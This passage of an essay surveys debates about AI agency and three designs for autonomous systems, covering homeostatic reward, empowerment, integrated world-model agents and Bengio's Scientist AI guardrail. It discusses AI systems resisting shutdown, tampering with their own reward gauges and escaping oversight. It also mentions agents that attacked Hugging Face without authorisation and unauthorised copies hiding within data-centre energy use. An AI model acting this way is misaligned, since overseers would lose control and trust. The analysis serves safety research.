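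| Training | If it comes from imitation | If it comes from training on success | If it comes from general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Present | Absent | Present |
| Full text, then reinforcement learning | Present | Present | Present |
| Survival themes removed | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Survival themes removed, then reinforcement learning | Absent | Present | Present |

The third row matters most for the knowledge-first view. If a capable model acted to keep itself running despite having read almost nothing about survival and having had no practice in pursuing goals, neither imitation nor training on success could easily explain its behavior.

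The experiment would be hard to do well. Survival comes up in recipes, medical advice and insurance contracts, as well as in stories about sinking ships. If researchers removed too little, the model could infer the theme from what remained. If they removed too much, it might not understand that running out of energy ends its part in the simulation, so they would have to check that it could still predict this. They would also have to match the two models on general ability, because a model that knew less might fail to protect itself for that reason alone. Using small models would make the experiment affordable, but a negative result would not count against the view that goals appear only at a higher level of capability.

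## The argument that software cannot be an agent in the organism's sense

Suppose a language model passed all of those tests by protecting its place in a simulation, however the prompt was worded, after training on text that hardly mentioned survival. Some biologists and philosophers would still deny that it had a goal of its own, because they think a program is not the kind of thing that can have one. Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, has made this case in detail. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he compares living things with algorithms and concludes that "AI agent" is a misnomer.

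### The argument step by step

In its strongest form the denial runs as follows:

1. An organism makes and maintains itself, and it stops existing if it stops doing so.
2. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for the organism itself, and its most basic goal, staying alive, is its own.
3. An algorithm does not make itself. People supply its instructions, its data, its objective and the machine that runs it.
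4. Any goal the algorithm pursues is therefore, in the end, somebody else's.
5. To be an agent, a system must have goals of its own.
6. So an algorithm can only imitate an agent, however capable it becomes.

Jaeger extends the argument to intelligence. He counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, along with common sense, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent knowledge. He thinks algorithms are capable only of reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. This is the strictest kind of agency-first view, because it makes general intelligence depend on organismic agency.

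The argument depends largely on step 3. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines, and can be stored, erased and reloaded without changing how well it works. A cell can't be divided into program and machine in this way. Its genes encode the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding into shape inside the cell, under conditions that no gene specifies and that the whole cell has to maintain. In Jaeger's view, giving a program a robot body doesn't remove the difference, because people also have to provide the sensors and motors.

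Jaeger adds a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because the rules determine which moves are legal in every position, even though the number of positions is enormous. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. He holds that an algorithm always works within the small world of its code, its formatted data and its objective.

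### New uses and the problem of relevance

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base a related argument on affordances, the opportunities that a thing offers to a particular organism. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Its uses depend on who is holding it and what else is nearby, and knowing one use doesn't let anyone deduce the next. So nobody can list all the uses in advance or write a rule that would generate them. Organisms still find new uses, and new uses also arise through evolution, as when feathers came to serve for flight. Roli and his co-authors conclude that algorithms can't find new uses in this way because their possibilities must be laid out beforehand.

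That conclusion is premature. No person has a full list of a screwdriver's uses either, so the lack of one can't separate people from programs. And in a trivial sense a program can list the uses, by printing every possible string of up to 200 characters. The output would be mostly nonsense, but it would include "tie the screwdriver to a stick and spear a fish". Telling the useful strings from the rest is the hard part.

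Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* that no computation can fully capture how an organism picks out what is relevant to it. Their central argument is a regress that Jaeger had already described. An algorithm that solves a problem by search needs a limited set of options, and limiting them requires deciding which features of the situation matter. If that decision is itself a search, it needs its own limited set of options, and so on without end. A robot told to make tea could consider the colour of the kettle, tomorrow's weather and the price of milk, and would have to decide whether each was relevant. AI researchers call a version of this the frame problem.

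The regress stops, though, wherever something narrows the options without searching. Evolution did this for *E. coli* by giving it receptors for a handful of chemicals. Training could do the same for a neural network by setting weights that make some parts of a prompt count more than others. Jaeger can answer that the bacterium's filter serves the bacterium, while the network's filter serves whoever chose the training data. But that answer repeats step 4, so unless trained systems turn out to be bad at picking out what matters, the argument from relevance adds little to the argument from self-maintenance.

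Jaeger has since made judgement central to his argument. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast interview from July, he grants that current AI has plenty of intelligence if intelligence means problem solving. But he argues that it has no basis for deciding which problems are worth solving, because nothing is good or bad for a system that doesn't have to work to stay in existence. He also says that a self-maintaining device could be built one day, on a radically different design that nobody is actively pursuing. So he denies agency to algorithms on computers as we know them, but not to every possible artificial system.

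### Neighbouring positions

Xabier Barandiaran helped write the 2009 definition of agency. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), he and Lola Almendros apply the definition's three conditions to ChatGPT and argue that it fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce or sustain itself. It is hard even to say whether the individual would be the text in process, the trained network or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it runs.

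ChatGPT fails on normativity too, because its standards come from outside and it faces no risk of falling apart. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in how a model can often find a mistake in its own answer when someone asks, but not otherwise. That example is now dated, since DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its R1 model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, had begun to stop and correct itself unprompted. The point about risk doesn't depend on the example.

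They find that a model only partly fails the remaining condition, being the source of the interaction. A bare model reacts to prompts, but it also takes its own earlier output as input, and with notes, plans and tools it does more to shape what it will face next. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and runs his life from written notes. Engineering can evidently change how far a system meets this condition without affecting the other two.

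Barandiaran and Almendros nonetheless reject the label "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together without meaning. Jaeger firmly endorses the label, but Barandiaran and Almendros think it is wrong about parrots, which are living agents, and about language models, which do things no parrot can. They also distrust intuitions about what "mere" calculation could achieve. GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetical operations to summarise a short essay, which would take a person roughly 500 million years at ten seconds per operation and 40 hours a week. They call the model "a library-that-talks". In their view, it has no purposes, but its output has the structure of purposeful activity because purposeful people wrote the text it was trained on.

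The philosopher Luciano Floridi seems to hold the reverse. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he treats systems like ChatGPT as agents that succeed at tasks without understanding them. He uses a functional standard, proposed with Jeff Sanders in 2004, under which an agent interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that his phrase is backwards and that language models are closer to collective intelligence without agency. The two descriptions could both be accurate for the same chatbot, because Floridi means functional agency without understanding, while Barandiaran and Almendros mean that the chatbot draws on the intelligence people left behind in writing but lacks organismic agency.

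Mitchell also says that language models are not alive and have nothing at stake, but his position is milder than Jaeger's because he allows that software could be an agent.

The cell biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein distinguish organisms from machines by what each does when left alone. In 2016, they and their colleagues argued that a cell with enough nutrients will divide and move unless something prevents it. A computer, by contrast, waits for an instruction. A few lines of code can reduce this difference. The runtime in Szeider's experiments restarted the model after every response, and such a loop can run until someone stops it. The remaining difference again concerns self-production, since a person wrote the loop, whereas the cell inherited and rebuilt the machinery that keeps it going.

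### A map with a gap in it

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places animals, robots and programs on a map with three axes: agency, computational complexity, and how strongly agents interact with one another. Living things spread widely along the agency axis. Artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low, and a large empty region separates them from the animals with more agency.

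The map has no scale, so the width of the gap isn't a measurement. Solé and colleagues also define agency as regulating one's interactions so as to maintain oneself, which guarantees most software a low position. They do, however, offer a formula that someone could apply to new cases:

```
J(π) = expected total of V over a period, if the system follows policy π
A    = | ∂J / ∂π |
```

V measures how far the system is from losing its organisation, for instance by running out of energy. The policy π is how the system chooses actions. A, the amount of agency, is how strongly the system's chances of survival depend on that policy.

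A simplified version with invented figures shows what the formula rewards. V is 1 on each day that a system exists and 0 afterwards, and the example compares two policies over ten days instead of taking a derivative.

| System | Days survived if it makes an effort | Days survived if it does nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal that has to find food | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| The same animal in a zoo, fed by a keeper | 10 | 10 | 0 |
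| Chess program | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Program that has to earn its server fees, with no copy elsewhere | 10 | 3 | 7 |

By the formula, the animal loses all its agency when it moves to the zoo, although the animal itself has not changed. The last program makes none of its own parts, yet it scores as well as the wild animal. So the formula measures stakes, which depend partly on circumstances that people can arrange. If stakes are what separate organisms from machines, software could become an agent in the organism's sense without any change of material.

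Solé and colleagues expect hybrids to be the best way into the empty regions. Researchers have already connected nerve cells grown in a dish to robot bodies, so that the living tissue steers the robot and receives signals back. The tissue is fragile, and the range of behaviour is narrow.

### How well the premises hold up

Step 4 infers that a goal belongs to someone else because it came from outside. The objection to Hamidi and Deacon's argument about reward applies here too: organisms didn't choose their starting goals either. Jaeger can answer it in the same way, by appealing to what the organism now does to keep itself in existence. This answers the objection, but the argument then depends on the fact that nothing happens to the algorithm if it fails, rather than on people having written its objective. An engineer could supply both an objective and consequences for failing to meet it,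 much as evolution did for organisms.

Reinforcement learning challenges step 5. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that systems trained this way meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, because they act on an environment over time and learn from feedback to favour whatever contributes to success. If a chess program sacrifices its queen because such sacrifices led to wins in training, winning helps explain the move, just as food helps explain why a trained rat presses a lever. Butlin adds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably count as acting for reasons. Winning doesn't matter to the program as food matters to the rat, but minimal agency in Butlin's sense doesn't require that.

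Dung's profile also challenges step 5, which makes one demanding requirement about where goals come from a condition for being an agent at all. The profile has several dimensions of agency, each a matter of degree, so we can describe a coding agent as strong on planning and weak on autonomy without deciding whether it is "really" an agent. Jaeger would say that measuring agency by degree hides a difference in kind, since a simulated fire has no heat at all.

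Whether that comparison is fair depends on the kind of agency. Functional agency resembles addition, which a computer actually performs when it simulates it. Software that moves money out of an account has likewise actually moved it. Organismic agency looks more like a storm, which makes nobody wet when simulated, at least if such agency requires a system to build its own material parts. Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate self-production. In the mid-twentieth century the mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern that copies itself on a grid, and some programming systems let operations rewrite the program's own rules. Jaeger doubts that any such model could capture everything an organism might do, and he doesn't count the model as alive.

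Step 3 therefore seems right about ordinary software and organismic agency, but it doesn't extend to every possible machine. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that self-maintenance need not be metabolic. A person's habits, for example, can sustain one another and form an identity with norms of its own. If so, a robot whose patterns of behaviour lasted only as long as it exercised them might begin to qualify, whatever it was made of. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby built a distant precursor of such a machine, the homeostat, in the 1940s. It made none of its own parts, but it regulated itself by resetting its connections at random whenever its readings left a safe range, until it found a stable arrangement.

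Jaeger also told Brain Inspired that organisms make up their rules as they go along, whereas a program that rewrites its rules must still have some bottom level that stays fixed. But a cell also has a fixed bottom level, the laws of physics. Jaeger argues that those laws don't determine which structures a cell will build. By the same reasoning, a processor's instruction set doesn't determine what a neural network will learn. He answers that whatever a network learns was already in its data. That fits a model trained on text better than it fits AlphaZero, which produced its own training games.

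### What the denial predicts

Jaeger told Brain Inspired that his objection follows from how computers are designed and is not empirical. If software could imitate an agent perfectly, no behaviour would count against him, and the dispute would be about what to call things. In 2023, however, he also made predictions about behaviour. He said that algorithms could not compete with people at tasks that required choosing goals, using common sense on the spot, handling ill-defined problems or changing the frame of reference, and that they would depend on people to carry their effects into the world. He thought it extremely unlikely that an autonomous general intelligence would run free outside its intended environment.

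*Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) was an early, partial test of the claim about new uses. In it, 256 people and three chatbots proposed original uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human answers matched or beat theirs. The chatbots' training text may well have included similar lists, and naming a use is easier than discovering one with the object in hand. Still, a program can evidently produce uses that nobody listed for it.

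Ill-defined problems are harder to test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the aim. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barandiaran and Almendros listed it among tasks that were easy for people but still hard for that year's models, and added that such tasks were getting harder to find. Those early results fitted Jaeger's forecast, but they can't support a claim about what no algorithm will ever do. A high score wouldn't refute him outright, because he could call these games small worlds in which a designer fixed the moves and the hidden aim.

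The forecast that machines would need people as intermediaries has held up less well. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they used tools that people had built, but nobody had authorised the attack. Jaeger's remark in July 2026 that models have lately been plateauing doesn't fit the steep rise in METR's time horizons either.

So far, no experiment has clearly refuted his prediction that no language model will set its own goals. Evidence could hardly refute it, because if a goal appeared, he could trace it back to the training data or the objective. He also expects firms that replace staff with AI to find that the systems lack judgement. That prediction could be tested if someone specified in advance which decisions would count. METR's tasks don't settle it, because they come with clear instructions.

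### Harm and the two kinds of agency

The damage a system can do depends on its functional agency, which is how reliably it brings about an outcome when conditions change. A heat-seeking missile has nothing at stake, but it still follows an aircraft through a turn. The agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise had no bodies to maintain. People who worry about dangerous AI can therefore accept Jaeger's whole conclusion about organismic agency and still worry.

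Jaeger instead concludes that society should focus on the misuse and deceptive effects of present-day AI, not the rise of autonomous machines. The concern about misuse is sound whatever one thinks of agency. Jaeger's dismissal of the danger from autonomous machines doesn't follow, because an imitation of an agent that makes plans and gets around obstacles has real effects once someone connects it to real tools. Barandiaran and Almendros warn people who have shown that the machines are not truly intelligent against assuming that most of the risk was hype. Dung proposes using the profile of agency to ask when a system might seek power, and none of its dimensions requires the system to be alive.

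Organismic agency would still change the kind of danger a system poses. A system that creates its own norms can accept orders, but it can also revolt, and Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that language models' lack of such agency may be a safety feature. That safeguard is incomplete because, in Omohundro's argument, a machine needs no stake in its own survival to resist being switched off. It resists because being switched off would interfere with the goal someone gave it.

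## Three ways to design an autonomous system, and what each risks

Engineers who want a machine to work unattended for months have to decide where its goals will come from. Some give the machine needs and let it learn how to meet them. Others start with a predictive model and move memory, the choice of actions and continued learning into it. A third group wants to build intelligence without agency. Agency here means functional agency, since people would still make the parts of all these machines.

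### Starting with needs

Ross Ashby's homeostat, which reset its own connections at random until it was stable, had very simple needs. Each of its four electrical units had to keep a needle within a safe range and could try 25 random settings. If Ashby reversed a wire, the machine searched for a new balance.

The homeostat did not record which settings had failed, so its method becomes impractical as a machine gains units. If a random setting suits each unit half the time, four units will all have suitable settings about once in 16 tries, but forty units will all have them only about once in a trillion tries.

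Reinforcement learning is much faster because the system learns from each result, but somebody has to define the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. They define the drive, D, as the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and the reward for an act as the resulting fall in D. For an animal that needs only energy and water, each with a set point of 10, the simplest version is:

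```
D      = √( (10 − energy)² + (10 − water)² )
reward = D before the act − D after it
```

Here is what the animal earns from a meal that adds 2 units of energy:

| Energy and water before the meal | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 (hungry) | 4.12 | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| 10 and 9 (full) | 1.00 | 2.24 | −1.24 |
| 6 and 2 (hungry and very thirsty) | 8.94 | 8.25 | 0.70 |

A meal is worth most to a hungry animal, harms a full one, and matters less to one with a more urgent need. A fixed reward for eating would be the same in all three cases. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of turning a drive into a reward and found that rewarding a reduction in the drive worked best.

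Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. Adding up the rewards shows why. If D₀ is the drive now, D₁ is the drive one step later, and each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ, the total is:

```
total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × ( D₁ + γ D₂ + γ² D₃ + … )
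```

The bracket contains all the later deviations, so the agent can raise its total reward only by reducing them. If γ is 1, the bracket drops out and the route no longer matters. If an animal starts with a drive of 4, for example, its drive can fall straight to 0, or it can first rise to 9, which might kill the animal, and return to 4 before falling to 0. With γ at 1, both routes earn 4. With γ at 0.9, the direct route still earns 4, but the dangerous one earns 2.74.

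Agents of this kind also learn to act before anything has gone wrong. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which researchers had given animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had already begun to compensate. The simulated agents learned the same response.

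Reviewers for the journal eLife objected that people overeat and take drugs, which does not keep the body at its set points. Keramati and Gutkin can explain some of this, because an animal has to estimate from taste what a food will do for it, and very palatable food can make that estimate wrong. A robot could fail similarly. If its reward depends on a battery gauge, it can get as much reward by tampering with the gauge as by charging the battery.

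The formula also combines every need into one number. An animal with full energy and no water has a drive of 10, while an animal at 3 for both has a drive of 9.9. The formula treats these states as almost equally bad, although the first animal would be dead. Hamidi and Deacon's objection to single-number rewards therefore applies here too. One remedy is to give each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that Dulberg and colleagues found this arrangement more efficient in complex environments.

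The formula also doesn't automatically make an agent avoid shutdown. When all of an agent's needs are met, D₀ is 0, so its future rewards can add up to zero at best, and any later deviation makes the total negative. If shutdown ends the sum, a satisfied agent loses nothing by it. A hungry agent does lose something, because it misses the reward for eating. To make the agent protect itself at all times, the designer has to count shutdown as a large and lasting deviation. A designer who worries about machines that resist being switched off could leave this out.

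### Machines that can come to harm

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that can stretch and tear, with sensors throughout to register the damage. Such a robot would have to look after its body, and they hoped this would give information a meaning for the robot that it lacks for a machine that nothing can hurt. They also recognized that a machine that looks after only itself could be dangerous, and suggested designing it to share the feelings of others.

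Man has since tested a simple version of this idea in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), which defines vulnerability as a feedback loop in which a body in poor condition is less able to look after itself, so its condition worsens further. In the smallest simulation, one agent could either eat or pass food to a partner that had no other way to get any. Each agent's energy had a 10 per cent chance of dropping from high to low at every step. Agents that regulated only their own energy almost never shared.

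Letting the first agent see its partner's energy made little difference. Sharing appeared only when the partner's drive became part of its own:

```
D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive
```

An agent with both the coupling and the information passed food only when its partner was low on energy. In another experiment, the agents first learned how their own outward "expressions" matched their energy, then used this to learn to infer a partner's energy from its expression.

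This result illustrates, on a small scale, that knowledge doesn't supply a goal, since the agent that could see its partner starving had no reason to help. It is weaker evidence that machines with needs would treat people well, because the designers chose the weight of 0.5. A weight of zero would make the agent indifferent, and a negative weight would make it benefit from its partner's distress. The two agents were also identical, while people and robots are very different, so a robot couldn't learn to read human distress just by studying its own.

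### Curiosity and empowerment

Other designers give an agent drives unrelated to a body, such as curiosity. Curiosity is usually a reward for reaching situations that the agent's model predicts badly. The agent explores its surroundings until it can predict them, then moves on because the reward has faded. The well-known weakness is noise. A television showing random static never becomes predictable, so a curious agent can get stuck watching it.

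Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* adds that seeking novelty may suit video games better than the real world, where weather and other creatures already supply plenty of novelty and the harder problem is keeping things stable. It describes agents rewarded for avoiding surprise and gives the example of one that builds a house to escape changing weather.

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what it will experience next:

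```
E(s) = max over p(a) of  I(A ; S′ | s)
```

Here s is the present state, A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the choice of action conveys about the next state, and E is the highest value of I over all ways of choosing an action, p(a). If each action always leads to the same next state, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot on an open grid that can stay put or move in four directions can reach five states, so E is about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, or about 1.6 bits, and when it is switched off it can reach only one, or 0 bits.

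An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a direct reason to avoid shutdown, even without hunger, pain or a task. It also gains from each new tool, key or permission. A homeostatic agent with a full battery has no immediate reason to collect more energy, although it might store some if it expects a shortage. Whether a drive can be satisfied matters more for safety than whether it is biological.

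Yoshida and colleagues see bodily needs and curiosity as complementary, because curiosity helps an agent find food and water it doesn't yet know about. In *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), bodily regulation comes first and influences when the agent explores and which goals it sets.

A designer can also attach a drive to a language model. Robert Yang, a co-founder of Altera, told Mitchell how his team gave its agents a boredom drive (*‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, 2025). A number rises over time and falls whenever a language model classifies an event as interesting. If the number passes a threshold, the agent's decision-making component receives the message "You feel bored."

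Yang's team ran a thousand such agents at once in the game Minecraft. In one run, some agents went to the mayor because they couldn't find certain villagers. The mayor's son, a convert to an invented religion of pasta, combined the search with a religious event, and the agents planted torches to guide the lost villagers home. Nobody had planned this, but the team had assigned the roles of mayor and priest and told the agents to be sociable. The language model supplied the knowledge of how mayors and search parties work. Yang added that designers could give such agents every human quality except the fear of death.

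### What needs have produced so far

Homeostatic agents have learned more than their simple objective might suggest. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports on an agent in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. With no aim except keeping its simulated body in balance, the agent learned to find food, collect water, fight enemies and build shelters. Yoshida and colleagues also review other simulations, in which agents learned to control a whole body from camera images because they had to move to reach food, and cite work on a physical robot.

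Crafter's designers made food, water and shelter necessary for survival, so its world was well suited to turning needs into those skills. A world that never required arithmetic would be unlikely to produce agents that could do it. Much of the other work uses even simpler environments. Yoshida (2025) used a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs change, and the food-sharing agents had only two possible actions.

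More practical projects tend to borrow one piece of the idea. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives navigating agents a motivation signal that rises as the battery runs down and mission time runs out:

```
M = ξ₁ × (1 − battery level) + ξ₂ × (share of mission time used)
```

With both weights at 0.5, an agent that has used 70 per cent of its battery and 60 per cent of its time has a motivation of 0.65. Calculating motivation this way helps the agent use its resources efficiently, but the designer still chooses the mission and the weights.

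None of these systems comes near the breadth of a language model. This may be because little money and computing power has gone into them, or because trying to meet needs is a poor way to acquire knowledge that people have already written down. These explanations will be hard to tell apart until somebody trains a homeostatic agent at a much larger scale.

### Moving control into a predictive model

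*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that robots built on language models, like other language-model agents, reverse the biological order. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model, add images and movements, and let the system act for itself only in a short final stage. People learn language late, building on a model of the world they acquired by acting in it.

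Pezzulo and colleagues add that an animal's brain has some structure before the animal learns from experience. In rodents, the cells that later track the animal's position show organised activity before it has explored anywhere, and movement then aligns this activity with real places. An engineer could imitate this by building some structure into a robot before it learns. The researchers also suggest training the robot through social interaction, so that its model of the world includes human norms from the start.

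*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* sorts designs by who or what controls them. People and institutions control bounded services. In the usual language-model agent, the learned model shares control with the runtime around it. In integrated agents, the learned system decides when to look for information, what to remember, when to undo a mistake and when to stop. Reinforcement learning programs such as MuZero and Dreamer are early examples, because they learn a model of their environment in order to choose better actions.

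The expected benefit is an agent that copes when conditions change, because it has learned the consequences of its own actions. The risk is that developers have fewer places to intervene. If the runtime limits an agent to 50 emails an hour, an engineer can check the limit by reading the code, but if the agent has only learned not to send too many, the engineer has to test it. After 300 tests without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent that does 10,000 such tasks a day might then break the rule 100 times a day.

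Developers can, and probably should, keep some external limits on an integrated agent. But those limits can block only what developers can recognise from outside, and the reasons for an action are no longer in a prompt they can read.

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) is the best-known plan for an integrated agent. It combines a learned world model with two sources of cost, and the agent plans by searching for the actions whose predicted results cost least:

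```
choose a₁ … a_T to minimise   Σ_t [ IC(s_t) + TC(s_t) ]
```

Each s_t is a state that the world model predicts. IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designer builds in and training can't change. It could cover low energy, damage or, as LeCun suggests, a lack of joy in nearby people. TC is a trainable critic that learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the agent can avoid them. Another module adjusts the whole system to the task. The design thus gives the agent fixed needs as well as a predictive model.

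A robot's behaviour can change even when its cost function is fixed. For example, if the robot measures people's joy with a camera that detects smiles, it may learn to avoid sad people or to point the camera at a poster of smiling faces.

Parts of the plan work. V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. After this training, it could plan simple movements of objects in laboratories it had not trained in. But people gave it each goal as a picture of the desired result, so the experiments tested the world model and the planning but not the built-in costs.

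The Transmitter is sceptical of designs made from separate parts for perception, planning and action. It compares them with early computer vision, where researchers combined clever solutions for edges, shading and motion into systems that failed outside the laboratory. The warning applies less to LeCun's plan than to hand-made modules, since most of his modules would learn. It applies more strongly to the plan's cost functions, because balancing several objectives over months, which animals do well, is the part engineers understand least.

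### Keeping the intelligence and withholding the agency

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that highly capable AI need not be an agent. It could be a collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and running time. To design a bridge, one service might propose plans, another calculate the loads and a third look for faults, while people choose what to build. If a new kind of problem came up, a service that develops other services could build one to handle it. In Drexler's view, the collection would have general intelligence without any part of it pursuing a lasting goal.

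Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so the system would not settle on one theory while others still fitted the evidence.

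One use for it would be as a guardrail on other systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the risk of harm under every theory that it still takes seriously:

```
P(harm | action) = Σ over theories  P(theory) × P(harm | action, theory)
```

Suppose it gives a 95 per cent probability to a theory under which the action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and 5 per cent to a theory under which the chance is 40 per cent. The overall risk is about 2.1 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action, while a system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it.

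In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop this approach. The paper is a research plan, so its safety case rests on argument rather than tests of a finished system. The calculation above is easy with two theories, but a real system would have to approximate it over a vast number of theories. The errors in that approximation might be largest in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail matters most.

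It is also hard to keep a predictor from influencing what it predicts. If it forecasts that a bank will fail and publishes this, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training that scores published forecasts for accuracy would then favour self-fulfilling ones. The designer can instead ask the predictor what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which removes that incentive but makes the forecast harder to check.

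*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* raises more ordinary problems. A system that can't act leaves the final decision to people, but it may still influence them, and they can decide badly. They may stop checking its advice once it has been right many times, and if its estimates have a consistent bias, many people will make the same mistake.

### Whether a tool stays a tool

Anyone can turn an adviser into an agent by adding a program that carries out its answers. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would do this because agents have two advantages over tools.

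The more obvious advantage is speed. If a task has 100 steps and a person takes a minute to approve each one, approval alone takes an hour and forty minutes. A competitor who doesn't require approval may finish the task in a few minutes.

Gwern also argues that a system can learn faster by choosing its own experiments and calculations, which bears directly on whether intelligence needs agency. Suppose a material melts at some whole number of degrees between 1 and 1,000, and each test shows only whether it has melted at a given temperature. A learner that chooses the temperatures can halve the range each time and find the melting point in about ten tests. A learner that receives tests at random temperatures needs about 1,500 on average, because it has to wait for the two immediately on either side of the melting point.

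Drexler's approach offers a good reply to the argument about learning. Choosing actions helps a system learn, and a designer can confine those choices to one service. For example, a program that picks the next temperature to test has narrow functional agency, but it doesn't need internet access or a goal that extends beyond the last test.

The argument about competition is harder to answer. Since 2016, companies have turned language models that only answered questions into agents that browse, write programs and buy things, much as Gwern expected. The reply has to be that societies can make some profitable designs illegal or expensive, as they do with unsafe aircraft. Bengio's guardrail could help by letting companies keep their agents while a separate system checks them. But if the check slows an agent down, its owner has a reason to weaken the check, so the proposal depends on rules that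 competitors also have to follow.

The designs differ mainly in how easily people can find and change what a system is trying to do:

| | Needs first | Control inside a predictive model | Intelligence without agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Set points or other drives that the designer chooses; the agent learns how to meet them | Built-in costs, training rewards and the user's request | The people who ask the questions |
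| Who can change them | The designer, within limits that the machine can survive | The developer, by retraining; continued learning may also change how the agent pursues them | Users and the institutions around them |
| Likely failures | Hoarding, competing with people for resources, tampering with its own gauges | Exploiting gaps in a cost or reward, persisting when it should stop | Biased advice, too much trust, someone adding a loop that acts |
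| Ease of oversight | The needs are easy to read, but the learned strategies are not | Hard, because it relies heavily on tests | Easiest at the moment of action, harder for influence on opinion |

### Which machines to fear

The choice between these designs depends on where one expects danger to come from. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Ali Hossaini (2025) argues that most of the debate is about the wrong source of danger. Intelligence doesn't motivate anything, Hossaini argues, but a machine that seeks energy and reproduces could spread like an invasive species without being intelligent. Bacteria are the model for this fear because they kill many people without planning anything.

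Hossaini describes a crude robot from 1998 that used a simple neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and suggests that a similar machine could do widespread harm if it could also make its own replacements. That condition would be very hard to meet, because a robot's motors and chips come from factories and supply chains that no robot controls. Software is a better example because it can copy itself easily. In 1988, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, disabled thousands of computers even though it had almost no intelligence.

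Hossaini bases his precautions on the biology. He proposes engineering standards that would prevent autonomous systems from taking energy directly from their environment, audits of energy use to detect agents nobody intended to create, and containment methods from epidemiology. He also suggests searching the internet for such agents, much as researchers search for radio signals from other planets.

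An inspector could check these measures, unlike most proposals to teach machines morality. But they may apply to the wrong systems. A ban on harvesting energy would cover a solar-powered lawnmower that makes no copies of itself, but not a program that runs on a rented server. An audit would have to be extremely precise, because an unauthorised copy that draws one kilowatt in a 100-megawatt data centre adds only 0.001 per cent to the electricity bill.

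People who take the knowledge-first view expect danger from a very capable system that needs neither food nor shelter and pursues a goal further than anyone wants. The attack on Hugging Face fits this picture better than Hossaini's, because the agents were skilled and were pursuing a score. On this view, limiting energy-seeking would do little good, and developers would do better to limit what capable agents can access, test whether they stop when told to, and leave out drives such as empowerment that have no natural end.

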